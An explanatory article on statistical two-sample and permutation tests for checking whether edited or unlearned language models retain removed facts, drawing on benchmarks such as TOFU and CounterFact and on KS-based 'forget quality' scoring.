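# Statistical tests for residual behavior in edited and unlearned models

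## What the test compares and what it can decide

Model editing and machine unlearning change a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact, or remove a private person's details or a copyrighted text. Fully retraining a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types, costs too much to repeat for every such request, so the developer adjusts the trained model instead. Someone then has to check whether the old behavior is gone. One way is to collect outputs from the changed model and from a reference model, then run a two-sample test, a statistical procedure that decides whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. What the result means depends on the choice of reference model, and people who report it often read too much into it.

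### Editing and unlearning

An edit targets a particular fact or behavior. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so an edit might change "Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii" to "Barack Obama, born in, Kenya". Many test sets for editing use false new facts like this one because the unedited model would rarely give them as answers. After the edit, the model should give the new answer to the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and answer unrelated questions as before. This last property, called locality, is hard to preserve. When Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) applied an older method called ROME to one fact after another in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, the model kept its former answer to fewer than 4% of unrelated questions on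 one test set. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME for editing single facts, also reports that its edits work in only one direction. Changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the reverse statement takes two edits, so a model may still give the old fact when prompted in the other direction.

In unlearning, the developer names a forget set, the training examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the examples whose influence should stay. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a test bed for unlearning that many later papers use. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and trained language models on all of them. One question is about the full name of the author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930, and the answer is Moshe Ben-David. Because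 the authors are invented, a model cannot have learned the answers anywhere else. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest.

### Three models and two comparisons

The original model is the model before editing or unlearning, and the edited model is the model after either one. The never-trained model is a reference model trained without the material to be removed. Papers call it the retrained, retain, oracle or clean model.

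Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put the Tel Aviv question to all three models in *Leak@k*. The original model named Moshe Ben-David. The never-trained model named Amos Golan, a fluent but wrong answer. A model that had undergone NPO, a common unlearning method, also named Amos Golan when the researchers limited it to its most probable words. When they lifted that limit, Moshe Ben-David appeared among 128 answers. This is residual behavior in its simplest form if the never-trained model produces Ben-David's name less often.

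A comparison with the original model shows whether the edit changed anything, and the never-trained model is the reference for checking whether anything remains. On targeted prompts, those about the forgotten authors or the edited fact, the developer wants the edited model to differ from the original, but a difference from the never-trained model is a sign of failure. *AI Engram* (2026) plots image classifiers by their internal similarity to each of these two references. The ideal unlearned model has high similarity to the never-trained model and low similarity to the original.

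On unrelated prompts, the edited or unlearned model should match the original. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive associations from models that handle images and text, compares the unlearned model with a clean model to measure forgetting, and with the original "compromised" model to measure whether general ability has suffered. Even brief training can make a model differ from the original on unrelated prompts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a Llama 3 model further on computer code and then tested its continuations of Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the code (42 training steps), their test detected the change more than half the time.

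A difference from the original model on targeted prompts is weak evidence of success by itself. Maini and colleagues asked one of their unlearned models about the literary future of an invented author, and the reply broke down into "running running running". That model differs from the original, but only a comparison with a model never trained on that author shows the damage, because such a model would have made up a plausible career.

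For an edit that installs a new fact, the never-trained model is an incomplete target. If the edit changes Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya, a model that never saw his birthplace should not favor Kenya. The useful comparison is narrower and tests whether the edited model still answers "Hawaii" more often than the never-trained model.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats, so each complete answer to a prompt has its own probability. Together, these probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. The distribution is too large to write out, since Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary and the number of possible 250-token answers has more than a thousand digits. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective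 on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the only practical way to learn about the distribution is to draw answers from it.

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer each time. Two models can share that answer but have different distributions over possible answers. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to one TOFU question from models that had undergone different unlearning methods, and found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but clearly different distributions. They also examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had made to forget Harry Potter in 2023. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10%, though the true rates may be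 lower. Reisizadeh and colleagues have since found the same pattern for most of the methods they tried on three benchmarks.

One example also shows why a leaked answer proves little without a reference. The question, from a benchmark of news articles, was about the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, Poland, and the correct answer was 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but each produced 669 at least once in 64 sampled answers, as did the never-trained model. The relevant comparison is therefore how often each model gives the answer, which is a property of its output distribution.

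Benchmark accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, so two models with equal accuracy may make quite different errors. It is also usually measured on a fixed set of short questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites QAEdit, a 2025 benchmark on which edits that had worked on the edited prompt did worse when the questions were natural and the answers free-form.

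### The goal of unlearning

Maini and colleagues describe the usual goal of unlearning as a model "indistinguishable from one trained exclusively on the retain set". *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) turns this goal into a two-sample test, with a formal definition that can allow a small difference. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) explains that an auditor would take a statistical difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one to mean that the unlearning failed. Ribero adds that two training runs on the same data can differ enough to raise a false alarm.

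Scholten and colleagues define unlearning differently, as making the model stop answering the questions in the forget set while it stays useful elsewhere. The two goals diverge in Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU. They sampled 200 answers per question and estimated how often at least one of *k* answers would contain the correct answer, as judged by an automatic classifier.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
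|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Never-trained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The never-trained model scores well above zero, presumably because some of the answers are easy to guess. After NPO, the model scores between the original and the never-trained one, which is residual behavior. After RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, the model almost never gives the right answer. RULE-GradDiff is therefore much the better method if the goal is secrecy, but it leaves the model easy to distinguish from the never-trained one. With enough data, a test would reject equality for both methods, because the model scores too high after NPO and too low after RULE-GradDiff. A tester who finds a difference still has to check its direction.

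### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a tester asks the edited model and the never-trained model the Tel Aviv question 20 times each, and the edited model names Moshe Ben-David 6 times while the never-trained model names him once.

Each set of 20 answers is a sample. (Machine-learning papers often call a single answer a sample; in statistics the word means the whole set.) The null hypothesis is the claim that the test tries to reject, here that both samples come from the same distribution, or *P* = *Q*. The alternative hypothesis is that *P* ≠ *Q*. Gao and colleagues include the prompts in the formula. If π(*x*) is the probability that the tester picks prompt *x*, and *P*(*y*|*x*) and *Q*(*y*|*x*) are the probabilities that the two models reply with *y*, the null hypothesis is

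π(*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*) = π(*x*) *Q*(*y*|*x*) for all *x* and *y*.

When π(*x*) is zero, both sides are zero no matter how the models would reply, so the hypothesis covers only prompts the tester might use.

A statistic is a single number that sums up how far apart the samples are. In the example, it is the gap of five between the two counts. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the two models were equally likely to give the name, the seven mentions could have fallen anywhere among the 40 answers. A gap of five or more in either direction would then occur about 9% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.09.

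The level is the highest false-positive rate the tester accepts, often 0.05, and the tester must fix it before seeing the data. Since the p-value of 0.09 is above 0.05, the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

A test makes a false positive, or type I error, when it rejects a true null hypothesis, and a false negative, or type II error, when it fails to reject a false one. The level caps the probability of a false positive. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the difference has a given size. For a fixed number of answers, lowering the level also lowers the power. Suppose the edited model gives the name at a true rate of 30% and the never-trained model at 5%. With 20 answers from each, the test in the example has a power of about 45%, so it would miss this sixfold difference more than half the time. With 200 answers from each and mentions in the same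 proportions, 60 against 10, the p-value would be far below one in a million.

### Failing to reject is not proof of equality

A developer hopes to establish the null hypothesis of this test, but the test cannot do that. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the test. The same data may be no more unusual under many other hypotheses, including ones with a large difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, writes that a p-value can be evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it, and cites an estimate that about half of scientific papers mistakenly report non-significant results as showing no effect. Altman and Bland give the usual warning against this in the title of their paper,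 "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *Statistical significance and its critics* traces the fallacy to tests with little ability to detect a real difference.

Work on unlearning makes this mistake in its scoring. Maini and colleagues treat a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting, and *SALMUBench* treats a non-significant result as ideal. Under both readings, a model with residual behavior is more likely to pass when the sample is small, so a developer who wants it to pass has a reason to draw 20 answers where 200 would expose the problem. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because its null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds a stated tolerance.

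### The steps in order

The steps below test an edited model. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes all but the first two, from choosing the significance level to making the decision.

1. State the hypothesis. The tester names the reference model, the prompts and the way of drawing answers, and writes down which result would count as success.
2. Draw the samples, with the same prompts and the same settings for both models.
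3. Compute the statistic. Most of the differences between one test and another lie here, since a statistic can register only the kind of difference that its formula measures.
4. Find the threshold, the value that the statistic would exceed with a probability no higher than the level if the null hypothesis were true. Comparing the p-value with the level amounts to the same thing.
5. Decide. If the statistic is beyond the threshold, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and has evidence that the models differ on these prompts. Otherwise the tester reports that so many answers revealed no difference, and how large a difference they would probably have revealed.

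## Sampling outputs and using permutations to get a p-value

A test can detect only differences that appear in the answers the tester collects, and its threshold determines how often it raises a false alarm. A permutation test finds this threshold by shuffling the labels that record which model gave each answer. This requires no assumption about the shape of the output distributions, but the tester must define what counts as one observation.

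### Choosing the prompts

Tests of model editing usually use three types of prompt, all of which are in CounterFact, a widely used set of false facts for editing. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates them with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The targeted prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a paraphrased one is "The location of the Eiffel Tower is". An unrelated prompt, which CounterFact calls a neighborhood prompt, is about the Louvre, which should stay in Paris. The researchers make this last check harder by putting the edited statement, which mentions Rome, right before the Louvre prompt.

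The targeted prompt alone is a weak check because, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) points out, it is exactly what the editing method sees. A good result may mean only that the method changed the response to one string of words. Paraphrases test whether the edit carries over to other wordings, and neighborhood prompts test whether it also changes related facts that should stay the same. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are deliberately close to the edit. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), for example, an edit changes the city where Selma Kurz worked to London, and a neighborhood prompt asks for the city where Leibniz worked, which should still be Vienna. Such prompts are good at catching an edit that also moves other people from Vienna to London, but they reveal little about damage to distant topics. Testing for that damage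 requires text unrelated to the edit, such as the 25 random Wikipedia snippets, in five languages, that Gao and colleagues used.

The same three types remain the standard protocol in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). The usual scores, however, measure only whether the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. A model that completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Rome" half the time and "Paris", the old answer, 40% of the time still gets a perfect score. A two-sample test can use the same prompts and compare how often each answer occurs.

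In unlearning, the targeted prompts are questions about the forget set, and questions about the retain set replace the neighborhood prompts. Each type of prompt needs its own test because the reference model and the desired result differ between types. The tester should also choose all the prompts before seeing any answers, because trying many prompts and keeping only the ones that leak will produce a difference even between two identical models.

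### Decoding settings

Two settings control how a language model samples tokens. Temperature rescales the probabilities, and a low value concentrates them on the most likely tokens. Top-p discards unlikely tokens, keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than *p*.

Reisizadeh and colleagues varied temperature and top-p from 0 to 1 and found that top-p mattered more for leaks on TOFU. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, the leak rate stayed almost constant however many answers they drew, but leaks appeared at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. Their analysis of individual tokens suggests this is because a leak often depends on one unlikely early token, which a low top-p excludes. Once the model has drawn that token, the rest of the secret follows with high probability. The null hypothesis of a test at top-p 0.2 therefore concerns the truncated distributions, and two models can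 pass the test yet differ for every user who samples without truncation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make answers vary less, unless the low temperature is itself what the tester wants to study. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, temperature 0 also shifts the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Temperature 0 is also greedy decoding, which hides leaks that happen only occasionally.

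Both models need the same sampling settings, including the maximum length, or the test may detect a difference in settings. Gao and colleagues used temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens for both sets of samples. Each answer should come from a fresh conversation so one answer cannot influence the next. Repeated answers should stay in the sample. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of text generator, keeps natural duplicates because removing them would change the distribution under test. An edited model that gives the same evasive reply 60 times out of 100 differs from one that gives it twice, and removing duplicates would hide most of that difference.

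### What to record

The raw text is always worth keeping because the tester can compute most other records from it later. Most tests first reduce each answer to an embedding (a list of numbers, computed by another model, that is similar for texts with similar meanings) or to a single behavior score.

Scholten and colleagues formalize the score as a function that assigns each answer a number between 0, for no leak, and 1, for a complete leak. The choice of function can determine the outcome. Reference answers in TOFU are whole sentences in which only a few words are secret. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that word overlap and embedding similarity give high scores to answers that repeat the sentence but get the fact wrong. They instead used a classifier that checks whether the answer implies the reference answer, and a language model as a judge. For a benchmark of news articles with short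 keyword answers, they went back to word overlap. Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss leaks, because a model can pick the wrong option and still reveal the dangerous knowledge in its explanation.

When the tester can read the models' token probabilities, sampling may be unnecessary. Suppose the whole answer is one token, and its probability is 0.09 under the edited model and 0.02 under the never-trained model. The models then differ on that prompt, and no test is needed to show it. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, replacing one graded answer per question with the exact probability cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds. This method does not work for models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of the final answer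 then depends on the sampled reasoning.

### Turning answers into similarities

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compute a test statistic from embeddings. They draw *k* answers from each of two sources and score pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. One set of scores comes from pairs within the first sample and reflects how much that source varies by itself. The other comes from pairs with one answer from each source. If both sources have the same output distribution, the two sets of scores should be similar. The statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

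Twenty answers from each source give 190 similarities within the first sample and 400 between the two samples. These 590 similarities are dependent because each answer takes part in many pairs, so one odd answer lowers dozens of scores together. Rauba and colleagues therefore shuffle the 40 answers repeatedly and recompute all the similarities each time.

In most of their experiments, the two sources are the same model with and without an added instruction, such as to act as a doctor. In one, they keep the prompt and change the model, which is the comparison an unlearning test needs. Only two of the models they tried, SmolLM and Llama-3.1, differed significantly from GPT-4, and they write that most models align. But none of the other models is a copy of GPT-4, so the test failed to reject a false null hypothesis for each of them. Gao and colleagues, using a different statistic and about 250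 answers per model, could tell nearly every pair of models apart.

The results also depend on the tester's choice of embedding and statistic. None of four medical roles changed the answers significantly with OpenAI's ada-002 embedding, but all four did with each of three other embeddings. When Rauba and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with an energy distance, another measure of the gap between distributions, the number of significant roles rose from two out of eight to all eight. These need not be false alarms, since an added instruction probably does change the distribution a little. But a tester who can choose the embedding and statistic after seeing the results can often get whichever verdict they want.

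### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a tester samples 100 answers from the edited model and 100 from the never-trained model, and counts an answer as a leak if it contains the forgotten fact. The statistic for the permutation test is the edited model's number of leaks minus the never-trained model's.

1. Pool the 200 answers into one list, each with a label for the model that gave it.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that a random 100 answers now count as the edited model's and the rest as the never-trained model's.
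3. Recompute the statistic from the shuffled labels, repeating every step that used the labels the first time.
4. Do this *B* times, and count the number *b* of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one.
5. Report the p-value (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

The statistic can be anything computed from labelled answers, such as Rauba's divergence or maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities within and between the samples. Phipson and Smyth (2010) recount in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that Fisher described the method in 1935, assuming that testers would go through every possible relabelling. Two groups of 100 can be relabelled in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways, so testers use a random selection, an idea Dwass examined in 1957.

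A tester who can query the reference model without limit can draw fresh samples instead of shuffling. Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model to measure how far apart two samples from the same model usually are. Shuffling can be somewhat less powerful, but it reuses answers the tester already has, and new model calls are usually the largest expense.

### Why the false-positive rate holds

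The guarantee depends on the observations being exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If both models have the same output distribution and every answer is an independent draw, the real labelling is no more likely than any of the shuffled ones. The real statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled statistics. The test rejects at level 0.05 when the real statistic is in the top 5%, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

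This argument does not require a large sample or a particular statistic, so the level holds with 10 answers as well as with 10,000. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* relies on the same property for its tests of unlearning. A bad statistic or a small sample reduces power but does not cause extra false alarms.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives a full proof for random shuffles and identifies a condition that is easy to break. The shuffles must come from a set that forms a group, which means that undoing a shuffle, or doing one after another, always gives a shuffle in the same set. The set of all relabellings is a group, but the set of "balanced" relabellings, in which each new sample contains equal numbers of answers from both models, is not. Balanced relabellings produce too many false positives, though researchers have used them because they seem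 like a sensible way to cancel out real differences.

The "+1" in the p-value counts the real labelling as one of the shuffles. Many programs have left it out and reported *b*/*B*, which estimates the ideal p-value without bias but makes the test reject a true null hypothesis too often. Phipson and Smyth show that, when the null hypothesis is true and ties are impossible, *b* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *B*. With 20 shuffles, the chance that *b*/*B* is at most 0.05 is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, and the excess over 5% hardly matters for a single test.

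Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value matters a great deal when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Without the added one, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those p-values stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests. With it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of shuffles. The formula slightly overstates the p-value when shuffles can repeat, because a shuffle may then reproduce the real labelling. With 1,000 other possible values of the statistic, it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2%.

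### Nine leaks against two

Say that the edited model leaks in 9 of its 100 answers and the never-trained model in 2. With counts this simple, no random shuffling is necessary, because one can work out the result of all possible shuffles. There are 11 leaks among the 200 answers. A shuffle that gives the edited model *k* of them has probability

C(100, *k*) × C(100, 11 − *k*) / C(200, 11),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to 0.0243 for nine leaks, 0.0045 for ten and 0.0004 for eleven. The total, about 0.029, is the one-sided p-value, which counts only shuffles with an excess on the edited model's side. By symmetry, an equally large excess on the never-trained model's side has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.058. At level 0.05, the one-sided test rejects equality and the two-sided test does not.

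The choice between the one-sided and two-sided p-values depends on the hypothesis. Residual behavior is an excess over the never-trained model's rate, so a tester who planned in advance to look for it can report the one-sided 0.029. If the goal is indistinguishability, too few leaks are also a failure, and the tester should report the two-sided 0.058, because a one-sided test would miss the shortfall after BLUR-NPO and RULE-GradDiff. The tester must choose the direction of a one-sided test before looking at the counts, because choosing it to match whichever model leaks more doubles the false-positive rate.

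The two-sided result also depends on using an exact method. The textbook test for two proportions uses a normal approximation and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.030, which would reverse the decision. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such approximations suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but understate uncertainty in small ones.

When the data are counts, an exact test can have a false-positive rate well below its nominal level. With 11 leaks in total, the next less extreme split is eight against three, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.107. The one-sided test at level 0.05 therefore has a real false-positive rate of 2.9%, and the two-sided test, which needs at least ten against one, has a rate of only 1%. Hemerik and Goeman note that rejecting borderline results at random can restore the full 5%. But the verdict may then change from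 one run to the next on the same data, which few auditors would want to defend.

### What counts as one observation

The calculation above treats the 200 answers as independent draws, which is correct if they all answer a single prompt or if each answers a new prompt drawn at random. Most tests use several prompts and sample each one several times, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes this to what those answers share, including the prompt's topic and difficulty. The paper counts paraphrases of a prompt as the same prompt, which reduces 195 nominal prompts to 75 in one set of tests.

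If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can shuffle the model labels separately within each prompt's answers. This prevents differences between easy and hard prompts from being mistaken for differences between models. A rejection then supports the claim that the models differ on the tested prompts, but not that they differ on other prompts.

A test of a claim about a whole population of prompts must treat each prompt as one observation. The tester draws prompts at random from that population and computes one difference per prompt, the edited model's leak rate minus the never-trained model's. If the models behave alike, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the differences at random, recomputes their average each time, and ranks the real average among the results. The *evalci* software (Chandrahas, 2026) goes through all the sign patterns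 for up to 12 prompts and samples them for more. Five prompts are too few for a two-sided test at level 0.05, however many answers each has, because they allow only 32 sign patterns and so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

The two methods can give very different p-values. The table below splits the same totals, nine leaks for one model and two for the other, over 10 prompts with 10 answers per model. All p-values are one-sided.

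| | Leaks on one prompt | Leaks on nine prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited model | 9 of 10 answers | 1 of 10 answers on each |
| Never-trained model | 2 of 10 answers | 1 of 10 answers on two of the nine |
| p-value, shuffling within prompts | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| p-value, flipping signs | 0.5 | 0.008 |

When all the leaks come from one prompt, there is very strong evidence that the edited model has kept that one fact. But the leaks are no evidence about prompts in general, because nine of the ten differences are zero and the tenth is equally likely to be positive or negative under the null hypothesis. The first p-value is the relevant one for an auditor acting for the person whose details leaked, and the second is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether the unlearning method works across the forget set.

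Recent studies apply the same idea to other units. *RealSWE* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that write software, flips signs for whole repositories because tasks from the same repository are related. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of unlearning in English and Dutch, compares each question's scores before and after unlearning, with a test that ranks the differences by size and then uses their signs.

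Sometimes the models answer different prompts, for example because the tester has only an old log of the reference model's answers. Suppose each model has its own 20 prompts with 50 answers each. If any two answers to the same prompt have a correlation ρ, then with *K* answers per prompt the variance of a model's average score is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (*K* − 1)ρ.

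With ρ = 0.1 and *K* = 50, the factor is 5.9, so 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. Drawing more answers to the same prompts hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 200 independent answers. One answer to each of 1,000 different prompts would be equivalent to the full 1,000.

The formula assumes that the correlation is the same for every prompt. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, notes that a single value is only an approximation when questions are more alike in some groups than in others. Still, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage.

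In this example, a test that shuffles individual answers would reject a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. Each model's answers come in 20 batches of related answers, one for each prompt, so individual answers are not exchangeable even if the models are identical. Shuffling whole prompts, with all 50 answers to a prompt moving together, fixes this.

### Many tests at once

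An unlearning audit usually involves more than one test. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, and an auditor may want a verdict on each. Every additional test raises the chance of a false positive. Six independent tests at level 0.05 produce at least one false positive 26% of the time when all the null hypotheses are true. Mandujano Reyes simulated six comparisons among four equally good language models and got 19%. The figure was lower because the comparisons shared models, so their false positives tended to occur together.

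The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues use by default, divides the significance level by the number of tests *m*. Holm's method, from 1979, sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another, but Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more.

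Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. Their method finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and rejects the *k* hypotheses with the smallest p-values. It limits the expected share of false positives among the rejections to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The methods compare as follows on made-up results for six forgotten authors.

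| Author | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.013 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.380 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report residual behavior for five authors. Benjamini–Hochberg reduces this to four, Holm reduces it to two, and Bonferroni leaves only author A. Holm suits a report in which naming an author amounts to accusing the developer. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening hundreds of questions to decide which to sample more answers for, because one false lead among twenty does little harm.

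The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine language models and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant. Testing the same prompts again after each new batch of answers also raises the chance of a false alarm and requires its own correction methods.

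Small p-value limits require many shuffles. With 400 questions, Holm's first limit is 0.000125, but a test with 1,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.00099. The test needs at least 7,999 shuffles for any question's p-value to meet that limit.

Correcting for multiple tests helps a developer who hopes the audit finds no residual behavior, whereas in most sciences it restrains the researcher, who hopes to find an effect. The result of nine leaks against two, with its one-sided p-value of 0.029, would fail Holm's first limit if the audit contained just one other test. A developer could dilute real evidence by adding tests on harmless prompts, so the auditor has good reason to fix the list of tests in advance. If the question is only whether any residual behavior remains across the forget set, the auditor can avoid the problem by combining all the prompts into one statistic and testing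 once.

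## One score per question: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and "forget quality"

To get a single result for a whole forget set, a tester can give each question one score per model and compare the two collections of scores. Maini and colleagues did this for TOFU in 2024 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test and called its p-value "forget quality". Many later papers rank unlearning methods by that number. The KS test can detect a difference between two collections of scores, but its p-value is a poor measure for ranking methods.

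### The largest gap between two curves

For any cut-off *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the edited model's scores at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share for the never-trained model. Each share climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* grows, and its graph is the empirical cumulative distribution function. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|.

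Suppose the edited model scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on five questions, and the never-trained model scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.1. At a cut-off of *x* = 0.4, three of the edited model's five scores are at or below the cut-off and none of the never-trained model's are, so the gap is 0.6, the largest at any cut-off. With so few scores, a gap of at least 0.6 would occur 36% of the time by chance.

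Stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores leaves *D* unchanged, because only their order matters. For this reason the threshold depends on the number of scores and not on the shape of their distribution. With *n* scores from one model and *m* from the other, Maini and colleagues reject equality at level α when

*D* > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)).

If both models have *n* scores, the p-value is approximately 2 exp(−*nD*²). TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions, so the smallest gaps *D* that are significant at the 0.05 level are about 0.30, 0.14 and 0.10.

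Maini and colleagues preferred the KS test to Student's paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test because those two tests compare averages or medians. If one model scores 0.6 on every question and another scores 0.2 on half and 1.0 on the rest, both average 0.6, but *D* is 0.5.

### The truth ratio

The score that goes into the test is the truth ratio, which measures how probable a model finds wrong answers compared with the right one. For a question *q*, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase *ã* of the correct answer and five false answers *â* in the same format. One TOFU question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. The paraphrase gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and a false answer gives romance. The truth ratio is

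*R* = [average over the five *â* of *P*(*â*|*q*)^(1/|*â*|)] / *P*(*ã*|*q*)^(1/|*ã*|),

where |*a*| is the number of tokens in answer *a*. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not lose merely by being long. If the paraphrase gets 0.6 and the false answers average 0.15, *R* is 0.25, a sign that the model knows the fact. A model with no idea should have a ratio nearer 1.

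The ratio uses a paraphrase because training raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data, whether or not the model has learned the fact in a more general form. Maini and colleagues chose a ratio over a plain probability because two never-trained models that differ only in their random seed can assign quite different probabilities to the same answer.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TOFU test uses the smaller of the ratio and its inverse. A model therefore scores 0.25 whether it assigns the truth four times the probability of the false answers or a quarter of it. The second pattern can arise when unlearning pushes the probability of the right answer down too far, and the score doesn't distinguish it from knowledge of the answer.

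A truth ratio is computed directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling any answers. Computing a p-value therefore means treating the questions themselves as a random draw from a larger set of questions about the forgotten authors.

### Validation and first results

Maini and colleagues first tried the test on models whose history they knew. They trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on the same 90% of TOFU, scored both on those questions, and got a p-value of 0.90. For two Llama models, one trained with the forget set and one without, the p-value on the 400 forget questions was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. (A table in the same paper gives 1 × 10⁻¹⁹.)

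They then applied four simple unlearning methods for five passes through the forget set. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set. Gradient difference does the same and also trains on retained data, while KL minimization keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original model's. Preference optimization trains the model to give replies such as "I'm not sure". On the smallest forget set, no Phi model had a p-value above 0.001 and no Llama model had one above 0.01. Doubling the number of passes for Phi did not raise the p-value to 0.05 for any method.

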